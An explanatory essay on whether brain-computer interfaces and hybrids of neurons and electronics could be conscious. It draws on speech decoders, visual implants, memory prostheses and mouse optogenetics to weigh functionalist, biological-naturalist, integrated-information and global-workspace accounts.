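# Can brain-computer interfaces and hybrids of living tissue and machinery be conscious? Functionalist and biological answers

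## What a neural interface does and what the question asks

A neural interface, or brain–computer interface (BCI), is a device that records activity from nervous tissue, stimulates it, or both. People with paralysis have used such devices in clinical trials to speak and to steer robotic arms, and surgeons have implanted stimulating electrodes in people with Parkinson's disease for decades. Some laboratories instead grow living neurons on a chip, making the cells part of a machine. Systems that mix tissue with electronics are awkward for theories of consciousness. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, while their biological opponents hold that it depends on what living matter does. An ordinary human brain has both the organisation and the living matter, so the disagreement rarely affects what anyone believes about a person. But a system that is half neurons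 and half circuitry can have the organisation without all of the living matter, or living matter without the organisation.

Definitions of "brain-computer interface" (BCI) vary. In a 2024 *Nature* commentary quoted by the trade publication Neurotech Reports, Jacob Robinson and colleagues would count both devices that process recorded brain activity and devices that stimulate the brain on the basis of a computation. BNCI Horizon 2020, a European project on BCI research, excludes stimulation: "BCIs do not write to the brain." GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), an assessment for the US Congress, likewise covers systems that let people control computers or robots with brain signals. The broad definition suits questions about consciousness better, since a device that stimulates the brain can give its user an experience without any input from her eyes or ears.

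### Neurons and electrodes

A neuron at rest is more negative inside than outside. When channels in its membrane open, electrically charged atoms (ions) flow through and the voltage briefly reverses. This reversal, called an action potential or spike, travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, at up to several hundred miles per hour, according to BrainFacts' *Neuron Conversations* (2012). Spikes are all-or-none. A stimulus that reaches the threshold produces a spike of the neuron's standard size, and a weaker one produces no spike, as Mississippi State University's *The All-or-None Law and How the Nervous System Codes Stimulus Intensity* explains. A neuron's spikes vary in timing and frequency.

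Most neurons pass signals to each other chemically, across a narrow gap called the synaptic cleft. Kelly describes the steps in *Sending Information*, a primer for the Society for Neuroscience. When the spike reaches the end of the axon, it opens channels that let in calcium. The calcium binds to small packets of neurotransmitter, which fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap. The molecules drift across and bind to receptors, which open further channels that change the voltage of the next cell. Glutamate, the most common excitatory transmitter, makes that cell more likely to fire, and GABA, the most common inhibitory one, makes it less likely. Some receptors are themselves channels and act fast, while others start a slower series of biochemical reactions inside the receiving cell.

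An electronic part could reproduce the timing of a neuron's spikes without releasing any glutamate. Much of the dispute between functionalists and biological naturalists is about whether anything that matters to consciousness would then be missing.

An electrode beside a neuron picks up only a faint trace of all this. A spike measures tens of millivolts inside the cell but only tens to hundreds of microvolts outside it, and lasts under two milliseconds, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*. Software commonly counts a spike whenever the signal crosses a set voltage, so a "recorded spike" is an inference about what a nearby cell did. The electrode also picks up slower local field potentials, which sum the currents of many cells. Engineers can place electrodes on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or within the tissue. Electrodes within the tissue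 can follow single neurons, but they injure the tissue. Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, find no design that combines high resolution with low invasiveness.

Stimulation sends signals the other way, into the brain. A small current changes the voltage around nearby membranes, opens voltage-sensitive channels and may set off a spike. In *Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network*, Mishler, Yun and colleagues (2025) applied pulses of 15 microamperes to the motor cortex of two monkeys. A pulse evoked a spike in the target neuron between 25% and 95% of the time, depending on the neuron, and the odds also varied with how recently the neuron had fired. The mechanism of deep brain stimulation, which is used to treat Parkinson's disease, is still unclear. Ahmed, Alegret and colleagues (2025) report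 in *Interfacing with the Brain* that the effect on voltage-sensitive channels seems to play only a minor role. So although engineers speak of "writing" to the brain, nobody can yet write a chosen thought into it.

### Read-out, write-in and closed loop

A read-out device records neural activity and computes from it what a person perceives, intends or tries to say, which is called decoding. In current speech prostheses, electrodes record from the speech areas of the cortex, and software turns the signals into text or a synthetic voice. The device sends no current into the brain, but its user sees or hears the result and adjusts. Soekadar, Chandler and colleagues (2021), in *On The Verge of the Hybrid Mind*, point out that users learn by trial and error to produce signals the device can detect, so a device that only reads can still change the brain it reads from.

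A write-in device stimulates. Conventional deep brain stimulation delivers the same pulses all day whatever the brain is doing, which engineers call open-loop operation.

A closed-loop device both records and stimulates, and it uses what it records to determine the stimulation. In a simple example, adaptive deep brain stimulation, an implant tracks brain rhythms of 13 to 30 cycles per second, which are associated with motor symptoms in Parkinson's disease, and raises or lowers the stimulation to match. More elaborate interfaces decode an intended movement from the motor cortex and stimulate the touch area of the cortex, so the user of a robotic hand can feel what it grips.

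Mishler and colleagues built a loop in which the electronic part itself imitates neurons. They recorded spikes from three or four cells in a resting monkey's motor cortex and fed them to a few artificial units on a chip. Each unit added up its inputs and fired at a threshold. Two biological spikes a few milliseconds apart were enough to make it fire. The unit then triggered a pulse of current in the cortex, which could evoke a new biological spike and so help to fire another unit. Activity sometimes went round the loop several times. The team calls this a hybrid biological-artificial neural system, which is a fair name, although the artificial share was tiny. The experiment measured firing rates, not what the monkeys experienced.

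### What "conscious" means here

The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like, for the system itself, to be in it. Examples include feeling a toothache, smelling coffee and having a bad dream. Experience of this kind fades in dreamless sleep and under general anaesthesia, and returns on waking.

Behaviour is an uncertain guide to consciousness, because unresponsive people may still be having experiences, as dreamers do. *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness* (Storm, Klink and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes such inner experiences in its definition. Neurons also stay active when experience stops, as in deep sleep. In a generalised seizure they fire at their maximum and in close synchrony while the person is unconscious, as *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and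 colleagues) emphasises in its account of integrated information theory. Living, firing neurons are therefore not enough for consciousness, even inside a human head, so any biological theory has to name something more specific.

Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. It seems to many people that a machine could have a good deal of access without any experience. If a device produces the sentence "I am in pain", we can conclude that some information reached its output, but not whether anyone felt pain, or who did.

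### Two camps and an outsider

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states. Just as a heart is whatever pumps the blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium, pain is whatever has pain's causal role. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mental state, whatever system carries it out. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, blame much confusion in the literature on conflating the two. Global workspace theory is a well-known functionalist theory, on which a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Its proponent Stanislas Dehaene accepts that a machine could in principle have the same architecture.

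Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on specific processes in living brains or organisms, and that running the same program does not necessarily reproduce them. John Searle made the comparison with digestion, pointing out that a computer simulation of a stomach doesn't digest anything. Proponents disagree about which processes matter. Candidates include the chemistry of synapses and how the body regulates itself to stay alive.

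The philosopher Ned Block describes the disagreement in terms of role and realizer. The role is a pattern of causes and effects, and the realizer is the physical mechanism that fills it. Human brains have both, so studying them has not shown which one consciousness needs. Because a realizer is a mechanism rather than a specific set of materials, a biological naturalist who thinks consciousness needs the realizer could still accept that some other material might do what nerve tissue does.

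Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a physical system's irreducible power to affect itself. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of that power disappears when the system is divided into parts in the way that reduces it least, and is close to zero for a heap of sand.

IIT belongs to neither camp. It holds that a machine with the same physical cause-and-effect structure as a brain would have the same experience, even without living tissue. But running the right program is not enough, because the same program can run on hardware whose parts influence one another in quite different ways. Chandaria and colleagues describe an example from earlier work by IIT researchers, in which a network of four units that feed back on one another has a Φ of about 391 in the theory's own units, while a computer of 117 units that always gives the same outputs as the network has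 a Φ below 6. Chandaria and colleagues call IIT functionalist in a wider sense, because more than one material could have the causal structure it requires. However, the theory's proponents, in their summary in Mudrik and colleagues, describe an experience as "not a computation, a function, or a process". IIT is most useful as a contrast to both camps, because it makes a hybrid's consciousness depend on physical wiring, which neither the program nor the presence of living cells determines.

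### Three questions

"Can a brain–computer interface be conscious?" can mean at least three things.

1. Does the user's experience change?
2. Does the device have experience of its own?
3. Do user and device together form one subject, that is, a single bearer of experience?

A cochlear implant shows how the answers can differ. It converts sound into electrical pulses for the auditory nerve, which can allow a deaf person to hear. This plainly changes her experience, but it does not follow that the sound processor hears anything. The processor broadcasts nothing to a set of specialised systems, it contains no living tissue, and Chandaria and colleagues judge conventional chips unlikely to have a high Φ. The joint-subject question is harder. The obvious description is that the patient is the only subject and the implant causes her experiences from outside, much as a hearing aid does. Someone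 who thinks the physical basis of hearing runs all the way from microphone to cortex would count the implant as part of the subject, and the patient's reports about her hearing could not refute that view.

Separating the questions also helps avoid treating evidence about one as evidence about another. A user's testimony is direct evidence about her own experience but hardly any evidence about the device's. Close integration doesn't settle who the subject is either. Soekadar and colleagues use "hybrid mind" for a brain and an artificial system that exchange information both ways and adapt to each other, and they ask whether the hardware is legally part of the person or a separate artefact. A court could reasonably protect an implant as part of someone's body without deciding that it takes part in her experience.

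### Six cases

The six cases below range from devices in clinical trials to thought experiments. A, B, C and E exist, at least as experiments, while D and F are imaginary.

- **Case A, a speech decoder.** Electrodes record a paralysed person's attempts to speak, and software produces the words. In the best result that Mavrych and colleagues review, one user's device got 97.5% of words right. It only reads, so it is the plainest test of whether a device that produces first-person sentences has any claim to a first person.

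- **Case B, a visual-cortex stimulator.** A camera's signal becomes pulses to the visual cortex of a blind person, who may see spots of light. Researchers have implanted such devices in a small number of volunteers. The user's experience changes by design.

- **Case C, a memory prosthesis.** This device records from the hippocampus, a region that memory depends on, computes a pattern of stimulation and delivers it to the same region. Researchers have tried it in patients who already had electrodes in place for epilepsy. Part of the path from one brain state to the next now runs through a computation outside the tissue.

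- **Case D, a chip that replaces a brain region.** Imagine that a surgeon removes a piece of cortex and installs a circuit that gives the rest of the brain exactly the signals the piece would have given. Nobody has done this. The loop that Mishler and colleagues built is a distant relative, but it added connections to a healthy cortex and replaced none of it. The chip might have no experience of its own and still be part of a conscious subject, as is presumably true of any single neuron.

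- **Case E, cultured neurons on a chip.** Living cells grow over an array of electrodes that records from them and stimulates them. Such cultures are an established laboratory tool, some with thousands of recording channels, though Ahmed and colleagues note that neurons in a flat culture are far from their native environment. There is no user here, so only the device's own experience is in question. The case also reverses the usual suspicion about machines, because the tissue is alive and it is the organisation that may be lacking.

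- **Case F, a whole brain under replay.** Suppose a device has recorded every spike in a person's brain during some experience and later forces every neuron to fire again in the same order at the same moments. Replay, in this sense, means that the device and not the other neurons fixes what each neuron does. The tissue is alive and the activity matches, but the neurons no longer drive one another. The array in each of Mishler and colleagues' monkeys had 96 electrodes, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the case will remain imaginary for a long time.

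## What present interfaces read, write and replay

Cases A, B and C all have human users, and news reports tend to describe them as a machine reading a mind or writing to one. That description covers three different things: a device may extract information from a brain, it may cause an experience in its user, or an experience may move out of the brain so that the device itself has it. Working interfaces do the first two, in some cases very well. The third would matter most to functionalists and biological naturalists, and at least one author thinks that present devices already show it to be possible.

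### Speech decoders

The most detailed record of everyday use comes from a man known as T15, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Strangers can no longer understand his speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his nearly two years with a decoder. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice that imitates his voice from before his illness can read them aloud.

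T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, averaging 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the decoder got over 99% of the words right when he voiced them (at about 31 words a minute) and 96.5% when he mouthed them silently (at about 50). Ordinary conversation has no script to check against, so he graded the decoder's output himself. He marked 53% of sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly right.

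Stanford Medicine (2023) had already reported a comparable speed, 62 words a minute, from another participant with ALS, Pat Bennett. People can now use these devices for longer and more independently. In September 2026, the company Paradromics (2026) announced that the first person with its fully implanted system had talked to her grandchildren by phone, in words she chose herself.

T15 marked as incorrect one decoded sentence that ended "i am a big deal", which he had not been trying to say. The language model outputs probable English even when the neural evidence is poor, and probable English sentences often begin with "I". The "I" on the screen therefore refers to T15 when the decoding works, but there is no reason to think it refers to anyone when the decoding fails. Evidence that the decoder has a point of view of its own would have to be something other than its use of "I".

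T15 has to move his face or try to, which is tiring. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a decoder could work from words that a person only imagines. They studied T15 and three other people, who had between 128 and 384 electrodes along the same strip of cortex. The participants tried to say, imagined, heard or silently read seven short words, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. For one woman, software identified 73% of the words she imagined and 98% of the words she tried to say aloud. For another, it identified 92% of the words she listened to.

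Whole sentences were harder to decode. As three participants imagined sentences, a decoder identified the words in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14% to 33% of the words wrong, depending on the person. For the two participants who also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got 26% to 54% wrong.

These decoders work because an imagined word produces much the same pattern in motor cortex as an attempted one, only weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore also pick up some inner speech, which raises a privacy concern. Kunz and colleagues found a separate signal that marks the intention to speak aloud, and in tests on recorded data they trained a decoder to ignore speech that was only imagined. They also gave one participant a mental password that switched decoding on, and the system correctly detected whether the password was present 98.75% of the time.

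To find out whether a decoder could also pick up inner speech that had not been asked for, the team had a participant memorise a row of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. Many people remember such a sequence by repeating something like "up, right, up" to themselves. The electrode signals carried information about the arrows. When she instead had to remember a drawn line of three segments, which called for similar hand movements but is easier to remember as a picture, the decoder did no better than chance. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. But when the researchers asked people to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, and the team could not decode complete, intelligible sentences.

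So these devices extract information about experience, including some that the person never meant to share. The information is narrow because the electrodes sit in a region that prepares speech, and they pick up what someone is saying to herself much better than what she is picturing. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the decoded activity is the experience. A pattern in motor cortex could be a reliable by-product of hearing a word in one's head, while the hearing itself depends on activity elsewhere.

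### Stimulating the visual cortex

Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s showed that current applied to the surface of the visual cortex makes blind people see phosphenes, which are spots or flashes of light with no external source. Most devices now use electrodes that penetrate the tissue. These need less current than surface electrodes and can sit closer together.

*Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a 57-year-old woman in the Spanish CORTIVIS trial who had been blind for 16 years. She received an implant with 96 electrodes, 88 of which produced phosphenes. Electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart gave her separate spots. After training she could point out where objects were and recognise a few letters, which *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses* lists as I, L, C, V and O. Participants in this kind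 of research have described their phosphenes as flickering, pinpoint stars, some of them coloured.

The American ICVP project has implanted more electrodes in each person. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* reports 400 electrodes in the first participant and 512 in the second. Laws (2026), in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, reports that a third received 544 in an operation the hospital announced in October 2026. The team compares the result to seeing the world through the holes of a kitchen colander. This vision does not let anyone read, recognise a face or do without a white cane. Another device, Orion, has only 60 electrodes. *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that Orion users can locate a fist-sized target and detect a moving bar.

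Adding electrodes may not turn the spots into pictures. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, predict that the organisation of the visual cortex will limit quality for the foreseeable future. On 3 December 2026, Elon Musk said that his implant company, Neuralink, would soon put its visual device, Blindsight, into a person for the first time, according to zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*.

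Phosphenes are crude, but they are experiences, and the device causes them. The evidence is about as direct as evidence of experience gets, since participants can say what they see and use it to find things. Neither functionalism nor biological naturalism denies this, and a theory of consciousness that did would be hard to defend. The input to the cortex comes from a camera, and almost nobody thinks the camera sees anything. The experience begins in the patient's brain once the current arrives, rather than being transmitted from elsewhere.

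*The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 65-year-old man who lost his sight when the blood supply to both optic nerves failed. Nearly four years later, surgeons implanted an array of 100 electrodes. Two days after the operation, while researchers were testing single electrodes, he told them that he could see lights and movement in front of him. They attributed this to the stray phosphenes common after such surgery and tried to reassure him. When he insisted, one of them kept moving their arms, and he described the arms' position correctly every time.

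This was ordinary sight, through his own eyes. The formal vision tests took place with the array off, and he eventually read large letters. Before surgery, his electrical responses to a flickering checkerboard were nearly undetectable. They later became clear in his left eye but stayed weak in the right. The surgeons removed the array after six months. Some of the gain then faded, but a year and a half later his vision with both eyes open was still 11 times better than before the implant.

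With a single patient, it is hard to be sure that the stimulation was responsible, and the timing could be partly luck. If it was responsible, an interface changed what a man could experience for years, even though the device was out of his head for most of that time. The lasting change must then have been in his own visual system, so a device can evidently cause new experience without being one of the places where the experience happens.

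### A memory prosthesis

The speech decoder and the visual implant each send signals mainly one way. The hippocampal memory prosthesis takes its pattern from the person's own brain and returns it there, which is closer to what people imagine when they talk about moving mental contents in and out of a machine.

Robert Hampson, Dong Song and colleagues tested a memory prosthesis on epilepsy patients in 2018. Each patient saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. The team recorded from two connected areas of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, and built a mathematical model that predicted the firing of CA1 cells from the preceding activity. They then used the model to calculate a pattern of pulses, which they delivered to CA1 while the patient was looking at a new picture. Performance on the task improved by 37%, and later recognition of the pictures improved by 35%.

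In a 2024 follow-up with 14 patients, Brent Roeder and colleagues tested a more specific kind of stimulation. They used the model to derive a fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools, and stimulated the brain with the pattern for the category on the screen. Memory changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, with almost twice as many improvements as declines. The method worked best in people whose memory was already impaired and who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

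In these experiments, the prosthesis delivered pulses while the patient was looking at the picture, and the pulses seem to have helped the hippocampus form a memory as it normally does. The prosthesis did not store a recording of the picture or play a memory back, so the patient's brain did the remembering when the patient later recognised the picture. The tests measured which pictures people chose, not whether remembering felt any different.

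Still, unlike the speech and vision devices, case C shows that a computation outside the tissue can take a person's own neural activity as its input, and that its output can alter what that person remembers. The memory scores cannot show whether this makes the device part of the subject.

### Reactivating chosen neurons in mice

Current from an electrode spreads to whatever cells are nearby, but light can be far more selective. In optogenetics, researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel, so that a flash makes them fire. By shaping a laser beam into a hologram, they can activate several chosen cells at once without activating their neighbours. Nobody does this in the human visual cortex, but in mice it has produced the nearest thing yet to replaying a perception.

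Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues reported one such experiment in 2019, in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*. They trained mice to lick when they saw stripes of a particular orientation, and identified groups of neurons in the visual cortex that tended to fire together when those stripes appeared. Some cells could set off the rest of their group. Activating just two of these cells brought back the whole group and improved the animals' performance. Activating the same two cells could also make a mouse lick when there were no stripes on the screen.

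James Marshel and colleagues published a similar result that year, in *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*. They stimulated about 20 neurons that respond most strongly to stripes of one orientation. When the number of stimulated neurons passed a threshold, activity spread to many other cells tuned to the same orientation, and the mice responded as they did to real stripes of that orientation. The wider pattern of cortical activity also resembled the one real stripes produce.

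The similarity in behaviour and brain activity makes it reasonable to guess that the mice saw stripes. A sceptic can reply that a trained mouse will lick for any sensation it takes to be the signal, and that a vague flicker might be enough. A mouse cannot tell us which it saw, as a person with a visual implant could.

Work on memory uses a coarser method. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues engineered mice so that hippocampal cells active while the animal learned to fear one box became sensitive to light. When the researchers later switched on the light in a different, harmless box, the mice froze, a sign of fear. A year later the same laboratory marked the cells that were active in a safe box, reactivated them while giving the mice shocks somewhere else, and found that the mice then froze in the safe box, where they had never been shocked. The optical fibre lit all the marked cells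 within its reach rather than individually chosen neurons, and the light pulses did not copy the timing of the cells' original spikes.

All of these experiments are therefore replays only in a loose sense. The researchers forced a few cells to fire, and the animal's own synapses spread the activity to others, which is how two neurons could reactivate a whole group. In the whole-brain replay of case F, the synapses would play no part. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) work through this thought experiment in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* The mouse results show that artificially started activity can have the effects of a perception or a memory when it spreads through a working brain, but they provide no evidence about what would happen if it had no working connections to spread through.

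### Does experience travel with the signal?

John Hawkins claims in the journal *AI and Society* (2026) that interfaces show consciousness to be transferable between substrates, that is, from one physical material to another. To get from the devices above to that conclusion, one has to accept something like this:

1. What a person experiences depends on patterns of activity in her brain.
2. A device can take such a pattern out of the brain, hold it in another material, and return it with its effects intact.
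3. Whatever holds the pattern also has the experience that goes with it.

Excellent evidence, including phosphenes, supports the claim that experience depends on brain activity. Interfaces can so far take patterns out of the brain and return them only to a limited degree. T15's decoder reduces the firing around 256 electrodes to a string of words, and nobody could rebuild his state of mind from those words. The memory prosthesis returns a pattern computed by a model rather than the original activity. But engineers could conceivably do much better, so the case against Hawkins should not rest on the poor quality of present devices.

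Transferring a pattern of neural activity through an interface does not show that the experience goes with it. A thermometer can send a patient's temperature to a screen without giving the screen a fever. Consciousness may differ from fever in this respect, but functionalists and biological naturalists disagree about that, so we cannot assume it when using interfaces as evidence for it. Even a functionalist has no reason to attribute experience to a stored pattern, because a file of spike times on a disk interacts with hardly anything.

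The word "transfer" is also ambiguous, because experience could be moved from the brain to the device or copied. If it had moved, the brain should have lost it, and there is no sign of that. T15 presumably goes on thinking while the words appear on the screen. If it had been copied, there should now be two experiences, his and the decoder's. To find the second, we would need evidence about the decoder that did not come from T15, and none of these trials looked for any. They measured how many words were right, where people saw spots of light, which pictures they remembered and when mice licked or froze, all of which are facts about the living user.

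A defender of Hawkins could make a weaker claim based on what engineers have already achieved. They once could not put any part of the route to an experience into silicon, and now they can do so for the signal from the eye and for a step in forming a memory. Perhaps they will replace one step after another until no tissue is left. This progress is a fair reason to take the possibility seriously. But in every device so far the route ends in living cortex. A biological naturalist would expect people to see phosphenes and remember pictures for that reason, while a functionalist expects the same results because the cortex still has its normal organisation. Evidence favouring one view over the other would have to come from a brain in which artificial neurons had replaced the tissue that the experience depends on, and nobody has built one.

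## How functionalism classifies interfaces and hybrids

Without such a brain to examine, the case for functionalism rests on argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A mental state is the state it is because of its causal role.
2. Different materials can fill the same causal role.
3. So a system's material matters to its mental states only through the roles it fills.

If this is right, a circuit that does everything a piece of cortex did leaves its owner's experience as it was.

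Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, uses pain as an example. Tissue stress tends to cause pain, which tends to cause avoidance, anger, regret and calls to the doctor. Octopuses plausibly feel pain, though their nervous systems are very unlike ours. He also imagines friendly aliens who cry out when injured, protect the wound and swear revenge, but whose thinking runs on hydraulics or reflected light. It seems natural to suppose they feel pain too.

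These examples support the second premise less than they seem to. An octopus's nervous system is organized differently from ours, but it still uses neurons and neurotransmitters. The aliens have no neurons, but they are presumably alive, so a biological naturalist who thinks pain requires metabolism can accept that they feel pain and still deny that a chip does. Opponents also reject the first premise. They can agree that pain plays the role Schwitzgebel describes but deny that playing this role is what makes a state pain.

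Functionalists disagree about where the roles come from. Analytic functionalists, such as David Lewis and David Armstrong, think they are part of what mental words mean. On their view, as Pelczar explains in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, we can know without experiment that a mental state tends to cause certain kinds of behaviour. Psychological functionalists leave the roles for science to discover. Global workspace theory fits this second view, since nobody could learn from the meaning of "conscious" that brains broadcast information. Suppose an implant preserves all the everyday causes and effects of a woman's pain but very slightly alters how long pain stays in her short-term memory. An analytic functionalist has no reason to think that her pain is a different state, but a psychological functionalist might have one if the best theory of pain includes memory in its role.

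Computational functionalists hold that the roles are steps in a computation. Chandaria and colleagues break this view into three claims: the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle, a real machine could carry out the computation with feasible resources, and doing so would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. In a hybrid, the second claim also depends on speed, because an implanted chip must respond to the living cells around it within milliseconds. The third claim may fail even if the first two hold. For example, if part of pain's role is to release stress hormones into the blood, a chip that computes the right dose doesn't fill that role unless something also releases the hormones.

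### When a device implements a computation

To implement a computation is to carry it out. The usual definition uses a mapping, *f*, from the device's physical states to the program's states. The device implements the program if, whenever an input takes it from physical state *p* to *q*, the program's rules take *f(p)* to *f(q)* on the corresponding input. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require this to hold for every input the program covers, including inputs the device never receives.

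The problem is that somebody has to choose the mapping. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) illustrate this in *From Maps to Metabolism* with a circuit that has two inputs and one output. The output is 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The circuit computes AND if 5 volts stands for "true", and OR if 0 volts does. They concede that larger circuits allow fewer consistent readings, but think that some choice always remains.

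In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had done much to establish functionalism, argued that any physical object implements any computation over some stretch of time, given enough freedom in how its physical states are mapped to computational ones. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that if the right computation were enough for consciousness, rocks would be conscious. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to say which mappings count.

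### Grain, functions and boundary

To say whether a given hybrid is conscious, a functionalist who has settled what implementation is still has to decide how finely to describe the hybrid, which of its functions matter, and where the system begins and ends.

The level of detail is called the grain. Pelczar shows how much depends on it with a version of Ned Block's Blockhead thought experiment. Surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the cut nerves by radio to a computer with an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer looks up the current state of the body's senses in the first column, sends the muscles the command in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. The spreadsheets are so complete that in any situation the body would do exactly what it would have done with its old brain.

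Blockhead is an extreme hybrid, a living human body run by a lookup table. Input-output functionalists think it has the original person's mind, because its motor signals depend on its sensory signals in the same way that person's did. Pelczar defends a version of this view, but he reports that most functionalists reject it because they think the detailed processing between input and output matters too.

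The chip that replaces a piece of cortex in case D gets a different verdict at each grain:

- **Behaviour.** The patient acts as before, so her mind is the same. A lookup table inside the chip would do.
- **Brain regions.** The chip does for the other regions what the old tissue did, so it passes again, whatever is inside it.
- **Neurons.** The chip needs parts that correspond to the lost neurons and affect one another as they did. A chip that reaches the same output by a shortcut fails, and any experience that depended on the missing steps may be gone.
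- **Molecules.** The chip also needs counterparts to the slow biochemical reactions inside each cell. In practice this might mean growing new tissue, and a functionalist who insists on it would agree with a biological naturalist about almost every device.

The coarsest grain makes Blockhead conscious, which many people find hard to believe. A very fine grain may imply that no two people ever share a kind of mental state, since no two brains match in every detail. Functionalists have no agreed way to choose a grain between these extremes. Chandaria and colleagues model the effect of this choice by combining evidence about a system with a person's confidence in each grain. For present language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on that confidence and on how one reads the evidence. These figures illustrate sensitivity to assumptions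 and are not estimates. The same difficulty in choosing a grain would arise for a hybrid.

It also matters which function is replaced. The memory prosthesis in case C takes over a step in forming a memory. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain cannot form lasting memories of events, but they still see, feel pain and hold conversations. A complete artificial hippocampus would therefore replace something that moment-to-moment experience evidently doesn't depend on. We would learn much less from it than from replacing whatever consciousness does depend on, and functionalists disagree about what that is.

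The boundary is the hardest of these choices for a hybrid. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) proposes a framework for dividing a task between living cells and an artificial model, in which a component called an orchestrator coordinates the two and parts of the computation can be reassigned. Suppose the orchestrator moves a job from the cells to the software halfway through a task. Someone assessing only the cells will find that they have lost a function, while someone assessing the whole system will find no important change. The same problem arises with T15 and his speech decoder, which can produce fluent speech only together. It doesn't follow that the pair is a subject, but a functionalist needs a reason for drawing the boundary around T15 alone.

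### Is the device part of the workspace?

Global workspace theory holds that broadcasting is the function that matters for consciousness, and that work that stays inside one specialised process, such as memory retrieval, is unconscious. The classifications below are inferences from Schwitzgebel's account of the theory, and a workspace theorist might dispute some of them.

The speech decoder in case A lies outside T15's workspace, and its role is closer to that of a tongue. It only reads his brain activity, so he finds out what it has written by looking at the screen or hearing the voice.

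The decoder doesn't seem to have a workspace either, since it has no specialised processes competing to broadcast to one another. But engineers could add one. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that a self-driving car could be conscious after a few modifications. Schwitzgebel describes the design as needing several input and output modules, a memory store and a central hub that connects them. On the simplest version of the theory, a speech decoder with that layout would be conscious too. Anyone who finds this impossible to believe has to add a requirement to the theory, and whether the device counts as conscious will then depend on that requirement.

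The visual-cortex stimulator in case B supplies input to the workspace. Its pulses start activity in the visual cortex, and if that activity wins the competition for broadcast, the user sees a phosphene that she can describe, remember and reach for. The device does a crude version of the eye's job and, like the eye, is not part of the workspace. The theory also predicts that a pulse that excites the visual cortex but never leads to a broadcast should produce no experience, even if it influences what she does.

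Case C is a little closer to the workspace. The prosthesis works entirely within the hippocampus, one of the specialised processes that exchange information with the workspace, so it is at most part of one of those processes. Being inside the skull and in a closed loop with living cells is not enough to make it part of the workspace itself.

To be part of the workspace, a device would have to help select, hold or distribute contents of many kinds. Kanai and Ma suggest disturbing whatever a theorist identifies as the workspace and measuring the effects on specialised processes, report, memory and control. Implants suit this test because engineers can change their state at will. If a change affects only phosphenes, or only memory for pictures, the device only supplies content to the workspace. If a change determines whether a sound, a pain or a plan becomes available to the rest of the system,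 the device would be performing part of the workspace's function.

Switching the device off would be a poor test by itself, because the effect has to be selective. A failed heart pacemaker can also end all broadcasting in the brain, and nobody thinks the pacemaker was part of the workspace.

This test assumes a fairly definite workspace for an implant to belong to. Dehaene thinks a content either enters the workspace completely or stays out. Daniel Dennett thought there was no single workspace, and compared consciousness to fame, which comes in degrees. On his view, there may be no sharp answer to whether an implant has become part of the conscious system.

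### Devices that monitor a brain

Higher-order theorists think a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. On this view, a visual signal can guide someone's hand without her seeing anything if nothing in her represents that signal in the right way. Applying this view to interfaces is again an inference.

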